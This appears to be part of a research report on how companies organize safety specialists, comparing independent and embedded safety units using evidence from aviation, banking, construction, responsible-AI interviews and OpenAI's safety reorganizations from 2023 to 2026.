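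An expert panel required by a 2020 law reported on Boeing in February 2024. It looked partly at the Boeing employees who approve designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The panel found that Boeing had reorganized the management of these employees, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture very differently. The regulator gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for improvement.

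The new reporting line also had limits in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening came off a 737 MAX in flight because the factory had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. An engineer who reports to the chief engineer can refuse to approve a design, but this does little to prevent mistakes on the assembly line.

### Why failures alone cannot settle the question

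Investigators can trace a decision in great detail. The Columbia board could establish who asked for pictures, whom they asked and why none came. This is good evidence of how an objection gets lost, but it gives little idea of how often objections get lost under one structure compared with another, because nobody investigates launches that go well.

Suppose that in 90 of 100 similar companies, line managers supervise the safety staff, and that the other 10 have a separate reporting line for safety. If each company has a 10% chance of a disaster over a decade whichever structure it uses, there will be about nine disasters in the first group and one in the second. Investigators would blame supervision by line managers in nine cases out of ten, although in this example it has no effect on the risk.

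Investigators also work with hindsight. A warning that looks decisive afterward was one of many at the time, and most of the others concerned problems that turned out to be harmless. A separate safety reporting line would have passed on those warnings too, and managers might have stopped reading them.

### Risk officers in banks

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit nearly all large banks at once, so researchers could compare those that did badly with those that did fairly well. A bank's chief risk officer heads the staff who check whether its lending and trading could cause large losses.

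Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score was based on factors such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk (smaller losses on their worst days) during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores in one year also tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

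The score measures a risk officer's standing more than the reporting line. Executives probably take an officer who earns half the chief executive's pay seriously, whatever the organization chart looks like. A bank's caution may also lead it both to pay its risk officer well and to take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks. This comparison can't remove the effect of a board that becomes more cautious and then both promotes its risk officer and cuts its risks.

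Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) tested whether the chief risk officer's reporting line was related to bank performance in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors had better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis, mostly in the sense of smaller losses, than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, had little relation to performance or were even associated with worse results.

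These results matter for a safety unit because they concern independence from the chief executive. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive is independent of the head of product. But if the chief executive wants the launch as much as the product team does, this reporting line only keeps the head of product from blocking an objection, and the chief executive can still overrule it. Aebi and colleagues' finding suggests that a line to the board may also be worth having.

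Still, both studies measured losses to the bank and its shareholders, who have their own reasons to want a careful risk officer. The result may be weaker where other people bear the harm. British banks also had independent risk functions before the crisis, but Power and colleagues found that these did little good where nobody listened to them.

### Workplace injuries

The strongest statistical support for integration comes from workplace safety. Lauver and Trank recruited companies through business associations and safety councils in a Midwestern US state. Of the 112 organizations that responded, 54 completed the survey and 48 supplied usable data, most of them manufacturers. Senior managers answered the survey. The researchers took five years of injury data from the logs that US law requires and gave serious injuries more weight.

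Lauver and Trank found that companies with more decentralized safety had fewer injuries, with a correlation of −0.37 after correction for measurement error. The relationship was about as strong when they controlled for company size and the riskiness of the industry. They also measured alignment, meaning that safety practices support one another and that pay, training and evaluation reinforce them. Alignment had no clear relation to injuries on its own, but companies with more of it had fewer injuries after they controlled for size and industry risk.

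The questions on "decentralization" in this study covered whether each department was responsible for its own safety procedures, whether all departments had a say in policy, and whether people saw safety as everyone's concern. A company could score high on all three without having its safety staff report to line managers, and could still have a powerful central safety department. The findings therefore support sharing responsibility for safety widely, but do not show whom safety specialists should report to.

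The study has other limits. The companies volunteered, though their average injuries were close to the national figures. Having few injuries may lead a company to trust its departments with safety, and departments that run their own safety may record fewer of their injuries. Lauver and Trank suspected that decentralization works better when pay and evaluation support it, but they had too few companies to test this.

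In *Superior safety performance* (2007), Iain Cameron, Billy Hare and Roy Duff of Glasgow Caledonian University compared the accident rates of 101 British building contractors whose safety staff had different levels of authority. The 28 companies where safety staff could give orders averaged 745 reportable accidents per 100,000 site workers a year, against 1,909 in the 73 where they could only advise.

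Much of this gap may come from company size, which the comparison of authority did not allow for. Contractors with a turnover above £100 million had an average accident rate of 618, against 2,443 for those below £25 million. Companies that relied only on outside safety consultants had more than twice the accident rate of those with only their own safety staff, but most of those using only consultants were small. Among the smaller contractors alone, the difference was not statistically significant. The professional body for British safety staff paid for the research.

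Cameron and colleagues' results give some support to both positions. Accident rates were lower where safety staff could give orders, which resembles independence. They were also lower where safety staff trained their colleagues and vetted subcontractors, which involves them in the daily work. The 14 companies whose safety staff did all of these things and also handled environmental matters had an average rate of 520, against 3,233 for the eight whose staff did none of them. The groups are too small to test, but they suggest that a company can combine independence with integration.

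### Why injuries are a poor guide to catastrophes

Injuries are common enough to count, and the workers who get hurt often know the hazard best, which favors local responsibility for safety. But refinery explosions and AI catastrophes are so rare that a department's clean record is weak evidence that the danger is low.

An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had treated falling injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. On the day of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, visiting managers were on the rig partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without anyone missing a day's work through injury.

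An effect on catastrophes would be very hard to detect in data like Lauver and Trank's, which cover 48 companies for five years, or 240 company-years. If each company had a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, the expected number in the whole sample would be about 0.24. A sample this small could not reliably distinguish a structure that eliminated the risk from one that doubled it.

The bank studies are a better guide to rare, large losses because they measure tail risk. They support independence, while the injury studies mostly support shared responsibility. This difference may reflect the kind of harm each group of studies measured.

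### Moving safety staff closer to the work

Few researchers have compared centralized and embedded safety staff directly. In its March 2026 review, the Safety and Health Innovation Network found very little evidence from construction apart from a 2002 American study by Jimmie Hinze. In that study, projects whose safety specialist reported to the site manager had more accidents on average than projects whose specialist reported to a senior safety manager or a manager at head office. A company that cares little about safety may leave its specialists under site managers and also have more accidents for other reasons, so this correlation, like the others, does not show that the reporting line caused the difference.

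Helen Lingard and colleagues at RMIT University in Melbourne are studying this choice in a project funded by the construction company Multiplex. According to RMIT University's *The role of the health and safety professional in the construction industry*, they are comparing safety professionals who work full-time on a project team and report to the manager they support with advisers who visit projects and report to a senior safety specialist. The project has no results yet, and RMIT University's *The professionalisation of health and safety* notes that a final report is still to come.

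A French study, *OHS specialists* (Bisbau, 2025), followed a high-risk energy company with several thousand employees as it reorganized its workplace safety specialists. The company had kept them all in one department at headquarters, close to top management. Its managers thought the specialists had lost touch with the field and wrote rules that did not suit it, so they moved ten of them into the two divisions that deal with industrial sites. The first stage of the research lasted nine months, and the study draws on 22 interviews and 91 hours of observation.

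The move did what the managers wanted. Specialists who now regularly met operators and site managers told Bisbau that their work had become more concrete and that they understood some things better. But they also lost contact with each other. They had usually worked on a subject in pairs or threes and now worked alone, and specialists in different divisions sometimes studied the same problem without knowing it. At one safety event, a specialist and a line manager with a new part-time safety role gave opposite answers to an operator's question, because the manager had relied on a leaflet that contained an error.

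The specialists also lost power to stop work. One told Bisbau that he used to phone about a problem in a work zone "and the work would stop." Now, he supposed, he would have to convince his manager, who would have to convince another manager. This is the clearest description in the research of what a company gives up when it moves specialists into the line, but it is one person's expectation, and Bisbau calls her results exploratory. The company had also moved the specialists who stayed at headquarters into part of the human resources department, and that move may explain some of the lost power.

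In January 2009, by contrast, the American utility Xcel Energy replaced the separate safety departments in its business units with one that reported to the chief executive. Linda Limberg, who ran it, said in Johnson's *Position of Influence* that this gave safety "automatic credibility" and got people talking across a company of about 11,000 employees. She had an obvious interest in the new structure, though, and nobody reported whether accidents fell. Donald Groover, a safety consultant in the same article, agreed that being close to the top signals importance, but warned that safety staff must then avoid bringing trivial matters to senior executives. He had once reported to human resources on paper while dealing directly with the president, and thought the formal line mattered little where executives already valued safety.

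Minnick surveyed 3,200 members of an American association of safety engineers about role conflict, meaning incompatible demands from different people, but only 442 (14%) replied. The average score was 34.55 for those grouped with other safety specialists and 36.92 for those who supported a product line among colleagues from other fields. The difference is small, a bit under a third of the typical spread between individuals. Less conflict also doesn't necessarily mean more influence, since a specialist whom everyone ignores may face few conflicting demands. When Minnick asked what people would change about their jobs, 29% of their answers concerned support from management and only 11% concerned the reporting structure, with no clear preference for either structure.

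### Hybrids

The arguments so far combine two choices that a company can make separately: where specialists work, and who decides their pay, promotion and assignments. In a hybrid, a specialist works with the line team every day but has a solid reporting line to the head of the specialist function and only a dotted line to the team's manager. This is one form of the matrix described earlier, with the specialist function having more authority than the line team.

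Hinze's result comes closest to supporting the hybrid directly, since a specialist on a construction project who reports to a senior safety manager is in roughly this position. BP's arrangement after 2010 and NASA's technical authority also follow the pattern, but both were adopted after disasters along with many other reforms, so nobody can isolate their effect. Minnick's finding about role conflict supports the hybrid a little, because her diagram of a centralized structure shows a specialist with a solid line to the safety group and a dotted line to part of the factory, although her survey did not ask where people worked.

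Some companies combine independence and integration in other ways. At Rockwell Automation, which had about 19,000 employees, the head of safety reported to the legal department and also had a strong responsibility to the head of operations, while safety staff in each plant reported to the plant manager. This protects the head of safety's independence and gives plants early advice, but a plant specialist with an unwelcome finding has to get it past the plant manager first. Among the smaller contractors Cameron and colleagues studied, those that used both their own safety staff and an outside consultant had the lowest average accident rate, though the differences could be due to chance.

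The hybrid takes more resources than either simple arrangement, and it can fail unnoticed. The expert panel's finding about Boeing shows that managers who no longer formally supervise specialists may still influence their pay or furloughs. Specialists may also gradually come to share the product team's views, so a company would probably have to rotate them between teams and lose some of the knowledge they had gained.

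### Stopping a launch and shaping a model

Independence should matter most when the question is whether to stop, and integration should matter most when the question is what to build.

By the time someone has to decide whether to stop a launch, the fault is usually known. The engineers who worried about *Columbia* had already identified the right question but needed someone with the standing to insist on an answer. Because the line manager has a lot to lose from a delay, the specialist has to be able to disagree without being penalized and to reach someone who can decide. Design decisions come early, when changes are cheap and meet little resistance, but a specialist has to be involved to suggest them. In *The relationship between pre-construction decision-making and the effectiveness of risk control*, Lingard, Saunders and colleagues support this part of the prediction, finding that companies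 on construction projects chose more effective controls when they considered safety earlier. After the move, Bisbau's specialists understood the work better but found it harder to stop.

In an invented example, the best structure depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a model in development will have 100 faults that are easy to fix early and 100 whose fixes would make the product worse, even if made early. Testers embedded in the product team learn of 60% of the faults early, a separate unit learns of 20%, and hybrid testers learn of 40%. Product managers fix 80% of the easy faults they hear about early, but only 10% of the others. Final testing then finds half of the remaining faults. The safety side prevails on 20% of these if the testers are embedded and the product manager sets their pay, 70% if the unit is separate, and 60% in the hybrid.

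| Arrangement | Cheap faults fixed | Costly faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded, product manager sets pay | 53 | 15 |
| Separate unit | 45 | 36 |
| Hybrid | 52 | 33 |

The embedded testers do best on cheap faults and the separate unit does best on costly ones. The hybrid is nearly as good as the better arrangement in both cases, but this assumes that its testers keep most of their independence. If they got their way only 30% of the time, the hybrid would fix 42 cheap faults and 18 costly ones, fewer of each than the separate unit.

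For a safety unit in an AI company, the worst dangers are probably costly to fix, since a model's most dangerous abilities are often close to the ones that customers pay for. They are also rare and hard to see from inside a product team, as explosions were at Texas City. The evidence from banks and major accidents is therefore more relevant than the injury studies, although it covers fewer and less comparable cases. A separate reviewer would need computing time and staff that the launch manager cannot take away. NASA's safety staff lacked such protected resources before the *Columbia* accident. The reviewer would also need a way to reach the board when the chief executive wants to launch quickly.

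If the prediction is right, a company that puts its safety and research staff under one head, as OpenAI has done, should fix more faults early. It should also delay fewer launches over faults that are expensive to fix, unless someone outside the merged group still reviews each model before release.

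## What fast growth and reorganization do to a specialist unit

Growth can change how a company's safety staff work with the rest of the firm within two years, even if whom they report to and where they sit stay the same. Testers who once knew every engineer may now know only a few, and their influence may have fallen without anyone intending it.

### How size changes structure

In 1970 the sociologist Peter Blau used data on American employment security agencies to propose two general rules about the size of organizations. As an organization grows, it divides into more parts, though each additional hundred employees adds fewer parts than the last hundred did. The more parts it has, the more administrators it needs to coordinate them. Blau also argued that size reduces the number of administrators needed per employee in other ways, and that this reduction usually outweighs the increase from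 coordination, so administrators make up a smaller share of the workforce in large organizations than in small ones.

Haire (1959) had suggested the opposite, that a firm's supporting functions take a growing share of its capacity, just as an animal's skeleton has to grow faster than its body to hold it up. An executive who agrees with Blau will instead expect a safety unit to shrink as a share of the company, and may consider this efficient.

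Blau's theory that larger organizations need proportionally fewer administrative staff may be right for payroll, since the same software can pay 200 people or 1,500. It is less obviously right for safety testing, because the work depends on how many models and products the company launches and how dangerous they are. Later research on universities also suggested that the theory describes differences between large and small organizations better than changes within one organization as it grows.

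The management scholar Larry Greiner described those changes in a 1972 *Harvard Business Review* article. He divided growth into five phases, most of which end in a crisis caused by the methods that had worked until then. In the first phase, founders and employees talk often and informally. This becomes impractical as the company grows, so it appoints stronger managers, who set up specialized departments, budgets and formal communication. Lower-level managers then want more freedom, and top managers give it. When top managers feel they have lost control, they add company-wide planning and staff experts at headquarters. Line managers come to resent these experts for not knowing local conditions, and in the last phase the company relies more on teams drawn from several departments.

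Greiner generalized from earlier research and did not test how many companies follow this path. But the first transition is easy to recognize. A head of safety who can raise a worry with a founder over lunch doesn't need a formal procedure. Once the founder has 12 direct reports and a full calendar, the same worry has to go through a procedure, if one exists.

### From 20 safety staff to 60

A safety unit can triple in size and still have less time for each product team. In an invented company, for example, every product team launches something four times a year, and each safety employee spends 100 days a year reviewing launches.

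| | Early | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 200 | 1,500 |
| Safety staff | 20 | 60 |
| Safety staff as a share of employees | 10% | 4% |
| Product teams | 10 | 75 |
| Safety staff per product team | 2 | 0.8 |
| Launches per year | 40 | 300 |
| Review days available per launch | 50 | 20 |

If a thorough review takes 30 days, the early unit has time to spare. The larger unit can thoroughly review only 200 of the 300 launches, or spend 20 days on each. Although the company can truthfully report that it has tripled its safety staff, it would need 150 of them to restore either the ratio of two per team or the 10% share.

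Relationships also become sparser. Suppose each safety employee can keep up a working relationship with 30 people outside the unit, and that these relationships are spread at random. The share of other employees who know nobody in safety would rise from about 3% in the early company to about 28% after growth. Real relationships cluster, so some product teams would probably have several contacts in the safety unit and others none. An engineer on a team with no contacts who notices something odd has to look up a form or a mailing list, and may put off reporting it.

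The ratio of staff to teams overstates the problem if many of the new teams do harmless work. If only 25 of the 75 teams build anything that needs a safety review, the unit has 2.4 people for each of those teams, more than it had for each team before. However, someone has to decide which teams need review, and product managers have a reason to describe their work as routine.

### When the founders' way of working changes

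Growth also changes the terms on which people work for a company. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied this in young technology firms in Silicon Valley. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) examined how founders' ideas about employment shaped personnel management at 100 firms. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) examined what happened when those ideas changed. The study covered 173 firms with at least 10 employees, most of them no more than 10 years old when researchers first visited in 1994 and 1995. Of these firms, 101 provided usable staff turnover figures.

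The researchers asked founders what model of organization they had in mind at the start, and asked current chief executives the same question about the present. They coded the answers on three dimensions: what ties employees to the firm, how the firm controls their work, and what it looks for in hiring. Most answers matched or came close to one of five types.

| Model | What ties employees to the firm | What the firm hires for | How it controls work |
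|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Commitment | Belonging | Fit with the firm's values | Colleagues and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct supervision |

About a third of the founders had the engineering model in mind, and 30% had a mixture that fitted none of the five. In 44% of the firms with turnover data, the current chief executive's model matched the founder's on all three dimensions. Change was much more common in firms where an outsider had replaced the founder.

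Firms that had changed their model lost more staff. The turnover equation implies an annual rate of about 7% for a firm that had changed nothing and 21% for one that had changed on all three dimensions, a gap of about 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues reported a gap of 3.9 points because they squared the difference between two square roots instead of subtracting the squares. The link remained when they controlled for the firm's age, size and industry, and for changes of chief executive.

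Leaving the star or commitment model was particularly disruptive, while moving from engineering to bureaucracy caused less trouble. The leading AI companies probably began closest to the star model, which in the Stanford sample was common among firms doing medical or other research and very rare elsewhere. They recruited accomplished researchers and gave them a lot of freedom. If they did start near the star model, they could lose more people when they introduce formal procedures than an ordinary software firm would. This is a guess, because only one firm in the turnover analysis went from star to bureaucracy.

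Long-serving employees seem to have been the most likely to leave. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years at the firm was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share who had joined in the past six months was about 5 points higher. Among the 54 firms with complete data, those with higher turnover also had slower revenue growth.

Baron and colleagues call their findings on changing models "suggestive, not definitive." They did not know exactly when each firm changed its model, so high turnover might have prompted the change. They argue against this partly because some of the changes with the highest turnover, such as moves to autocracy, would be a strange way to keep people. They also found that a new chief executive had little effect on turnover once they allowed for changes in the model.

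*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) extended the comparison to survival, stock market listings and financial value. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), changing the employment model did more damage than replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider. Replacing the founder did not by itself significantly raise the failure rate.

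The project did not study specialist units. But long-serving staff know whom to call, and a safety researcher who has spent three years winning the trust of ten engineers loses much of her influence if those engineers leave. At the average turnover in the Stanford sample, 13% a year, 57% of a group of colleagues would remain after four years, compared with 30% at a turnover of 26%. Safety researchers who joined because of what the founders said the company was for may also be among the first to leave when it changes its model.

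### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Researchers have interviewed many technology company employees who do "responsible AI" work, which covers areas such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Their work differs from that of people who test models for dangerous abilities, but both groups try to change products that other people control.

Two interview studies describe responsible-AI work when it was new. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, asked practitioners which organizational structures helped or hindered them and which they would like to have. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff. Their interviewees' companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, far too many for everyone to know each other.

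Most product teams were friendly, but difficulties arose when a recommendation threatened the launch date, because product managers controlled the time and money and executives had set the date. One former employee recalled being told, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Staff had better experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage, but teams often consulted them only after training the model. Some staff avoided the subject of ethics altogether. A researcher whom Ali and colleagues call Kate rarely used the word "fairness" and told teams she wanted to help them make a better product.

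Metrics caused a second problem. Companies judged teams on a few numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and responsible-AI staff had no comparable number. When they recommended a fairness test, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often no law or standard set one. An intern called James had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company went on as before.

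Frequent reorganizations also broke up working relationships, so staff who depended on goodwill had to rebuild it with new people. Some managers treated the company's structure as something to adjust continually, as engineers adjust a website. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier teams had tried.

Some of the interviews point to the invented company's problem of scale. A director named Siva, who did not work on responsible AI, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, and that small teams could not keep auditing every product. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but one would expect such ignorance where a few specialists serve many teams.

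The interviewees may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or worries about their jobs. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, or the most worried may have stayed silent.

More recent research describes a more established profession. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. The early studies described individual advocates who improvised, while those from 2023 onward report specialized jobs, regular fairness testing and oversight committees. Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets. This partly answers the complaint about metrics, although these targets reward recording a test more than changing the product.

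Responsible AI teams still lack time and staff. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues report that many studies describe severely understaffed teams, and that these teams often have to work to timelines set by model developers or product teams. Interviewees in studies from 2024 and 2025 said this meant they could do only superficial checks for bias.

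*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a study inside one technology organization that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI processes. The researchers sat in on meetings and held interviews. They had planned to improve the organization's templates and checklists, but concluded it was more pressing that many practitioners felt the processes had little to do with them. Better templates and checklists would not do much for a safety unit facing that problem.

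Most of this evidence comes from what specialists say about their own jobs. Of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, and only three systematically observed people at work. Hardly any followed the same people over time. An exception is Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023 and found that they thought companies were taking AI ethics more seriously. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company employs such specialists, though the review still reports a lot of criticism.

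### How often a company reorganizes

The damage from reorganizations depends on how often they happen. In a made-up example, a safety researcher can form two working relationships a month outside her unit and maintain at most 30. Each reorganization breaks 60% of the relationships she has, because people move to other work or leave. The table shows how many she has after several reorganizations.

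| Months between reorganizations | Relationships just after one | Just before the next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| 12 | 12 | 30 | 23 |
| 6 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

She needs nine months to recover from one reorganization. If reorganizations come once a year, she loses some influence for part of each year. If they come every six months, she never gets back to 30 relationships and has about half as many as she could maintain. The problem would be worse if she stopped trying to rebuild them, which would be reasonable after a third new product manager in a year.

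But moving people also has a benefit not shown in the table. An engineer who trusts a safety researcher may move to a team where the researcher knows nobody, and bring her in early on its next project. A reorganization could even help a safety unit that had become isolated. This works only if the engineers stay with the company and the researcher keeps doing work that is relevant to them.

### When growth helps

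Growth can also strengthen a specialist unit. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff in start-ups had more trouble getting support than those in large companies. A start-up that may run out of money in six months has little to spend on bias testing, while a large company can afford a dedicated team. A safety unit of 60 can have separate experts on pathogens and cyberattacks, while in a unit of 20 one person may have to cover both.

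A larger company also tends to have customers who ask difficult questions. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining a model's decisions gained support only after customers showed that they wanted it. Practitioners also used existing and expected regulation to persuade executives to invest. As strategic contingencies theory predicts, the specialists had more influence when their work secured something the company needed.

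Some loss of informal contact is worth accepting. A founder who settles safety questions over lunch may hear mainly from people she likes, and a shy tester on a distant team may find it easier to raise a concern on a form. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and had a committee to review sensitive cases. They mostly approved of this because it caught problems that would otherwise have been missed. Such a rule also applies to teams that have never heard of the safety unit.

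Tools can also offset a falling ratio. In the invented company, an automatic test that cut a thorough review from 30 days to 20 would let the 60 safety staff review all 300 launches thoroughly. But like the overnight test described earlier, this one would need updating as models gain new abilities, so the saving may not last.

### Access that depends on knowing people

A safety unit whose influence rests on personal access is likely to lose influence as the company grows, even if the founders remain sympathetic. The founders have less time for each person, the unit has fewer people for each product team, and a growing share of engineers have never met anyone in safety. The loss will probably be smaller if the company has already replaced personal access with a process that does not depend on it, such as a required review with enough staff to carry it out. The unit is in the best position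 to ask for such a process while its head still has easy access to the founders, although a formal rule seems least necessary then.

Reorganizations should make the loss worse, and if they come more often than people can rebuild their relationships, the unit should not recover between them. This part of the prediction has less evidence. It relies on a few interviews and on the Stanford findings about turnover, which concern changes in employment models. It matters for AI companies because some, including OpenAI, have repeatedly reorganized their safety work.

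A company could test both parts by counting unprompted requests for advice, as suggested earlier, and tracking the share of product teams that make them. If that share held steady while the company grew sevenfold without new rules or tools, personal access would be more durable than the theory suggests. Data from the months after each reorganization would show whether the requests came back before the next one.

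## Safety units at frontier AI companies, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work so often since 2023 that its history can serve as a rough test of the predictions in earlier sections. The test is rough because several things usually changed at once, and most accounts come either from the company or from people who have left it. The predictions are that a safety unit has more real influence when:

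- it keeps its own goals and has integrators whom the line units trust;
- the company's coordinating devices keep up with its pace of release;
- the company formally protects staff who deal with outsiders;
- line managers get its advice early and can use it;
- it handles an uncertainty that other units depend on it to handle;
- the people who can stop a launch have a reporting line that the launch managers do not control;
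- required reviews replace personal access before growth and reorganization wear that access away.

### OpenAI's reorganizations

The table lists the main changes. The dates come mostly from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* and Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team and promises it 20% of the company's computing power |
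| December 2023 | The Preparedness team starts work under the first Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment after both leaders leave, and creates a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, moves to other work |
| September 2024 | OpenAI creates the Mission Alignment team |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands the AGI Readiness team after its leader resigns |
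| April 2025 | News emerges that Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, has left the post |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment and hires Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness |
| July 2026 | The safety teams move under a vice president of research and safety, and the Preparedness team's work passes to senior staff in existing teams |

From May 2024 to July 2026, OpenAI changed the structure or leadership of its safety work at least seven times, or about once every four months. Each change affected only some teams, so most staff went through fewer, but a researcher affected by all of them would have had little chance to rebuild her working relationships in between. The Financial Times reported that the reshuffles had frustrated staff, according to The Next Web, which also cites a count of 12 executives who left OpenAI in 2026. The safety teams may therefore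 have suffered from a general habit of reorganizing rather than from neglect of safety in particular.

### Superalignment and its promised computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and company co-founder Ilya Sutskever, was responsible for working out how to safely build AI systems smarter than people. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. When Leike left, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

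Research on departmental power explains this fairly well. The team dealt with an uncertainty that most people thought lay years ahead, so no product team would have suffered that month if the researchers had stopped work. The team also relied on other people to honor its promised 20% of computing power whenever there was a shortage. A linking manager who controlled the computing budget would have been in a stronger position. The episode also suggests that a senior boss is not enough to protect a specialist unit, since few people at OpenAI outranked Sutskever.

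However, Sutskever had probably lost much of his standing by then. As a board member, he had voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman returned within days. If the team lost support because of that conflict, its fate is weak evidence about safety units in general.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the wider world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. He cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI moved the team's work into other departments.

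Brundage's complaint fits the prediction about outside ties. An adviser on readiness needs to talk to governments and outside researchers, and he had argued for cooperation with China on AI safety when Altman favored competition. If OpenAI limited what he could publish, he also had less chance to learn from people who might have corrected him. But he chose to leave, and a team built around one adviser often ends when that adviser leaves.

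OpenAI transferred Mission Alignment's seven employees to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August. The Next Web describes the team as the successor to Superalignment, but according to Platformer its job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. No launch depended on its work, so strategic contingencies theory would predict that it had little power. But its breakup is weak evidence about safety units, because it seems to have done little of the testing and safeguard work that defines them.

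### Preparedness from 2023 to 2025

The Preparedness team lasted longer, but Mądry, Candela and Scandinaro each led it for less than a year. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all." If that is right, the team lost much of its influence when he moved to another role, regardless of its formal duties.

By April 2025, a spokesperson said, OpenAI had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, and had spread the preparedness work across teams for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Changing leaders every year makes the group less likely to drift toward the product side's view, but gives each leader little time to win the engineers' trust. The safety staff may also have coordinated poorly with one another. Another former employee described safety procedures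 as "very siloed" and could never tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had kept those promises.

The Financial Times also reported that month that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The spokesperson did not think such descriptions were "very fair" and said the company's practices remained rigorous. If the report was right, OpenAI had removed the slack that would have let it fix faults without changing launch dates, which fits the prediction about release pace. Better automated tests could also explain some of the reduction, in which case the safety unit may have lost less than the shorter testing time suggests.

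### Safety under a research executive

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems at OpenAI for two years, announced that he was leaving. The company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that this came just after the release of GPT-5.6.

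Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions." Critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent than a separate one and has less leverage to delay or block a product.

Studies of safety specialists support Chen on the value of early advice, while the accident inquiries and bank studies support his critics on decisions to stop a project. Since the merger, Glaese can settle disagreements between safety and training teams, and she presumably knows more about the models than the chief executive does. But she also answers for research progress, much as the managers of the space shuttle program answered for both its technical requirements and its schedule. She could settle most disputes well and still be the wrong person to decide whether to stop her own division's largest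 project.

The Safety and Security Committee offers a more independent check. Altman was a member when OpenAI created it, but he had left by September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee had therefore become more independent of management by the time the teams below it moved closer to research.

According to The Next Web, the July merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead. If the first move had given safety staff the early role Chen described, OpenAI would have had less need for a second. More ordinary events could also explain the timing. The head of safety was leaving, and the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which gave it a reason to simplify its structure.

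### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Next Web, which had repeated the report before asking OpenAI for comment, later pointed out that neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and Scandinaro now works on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

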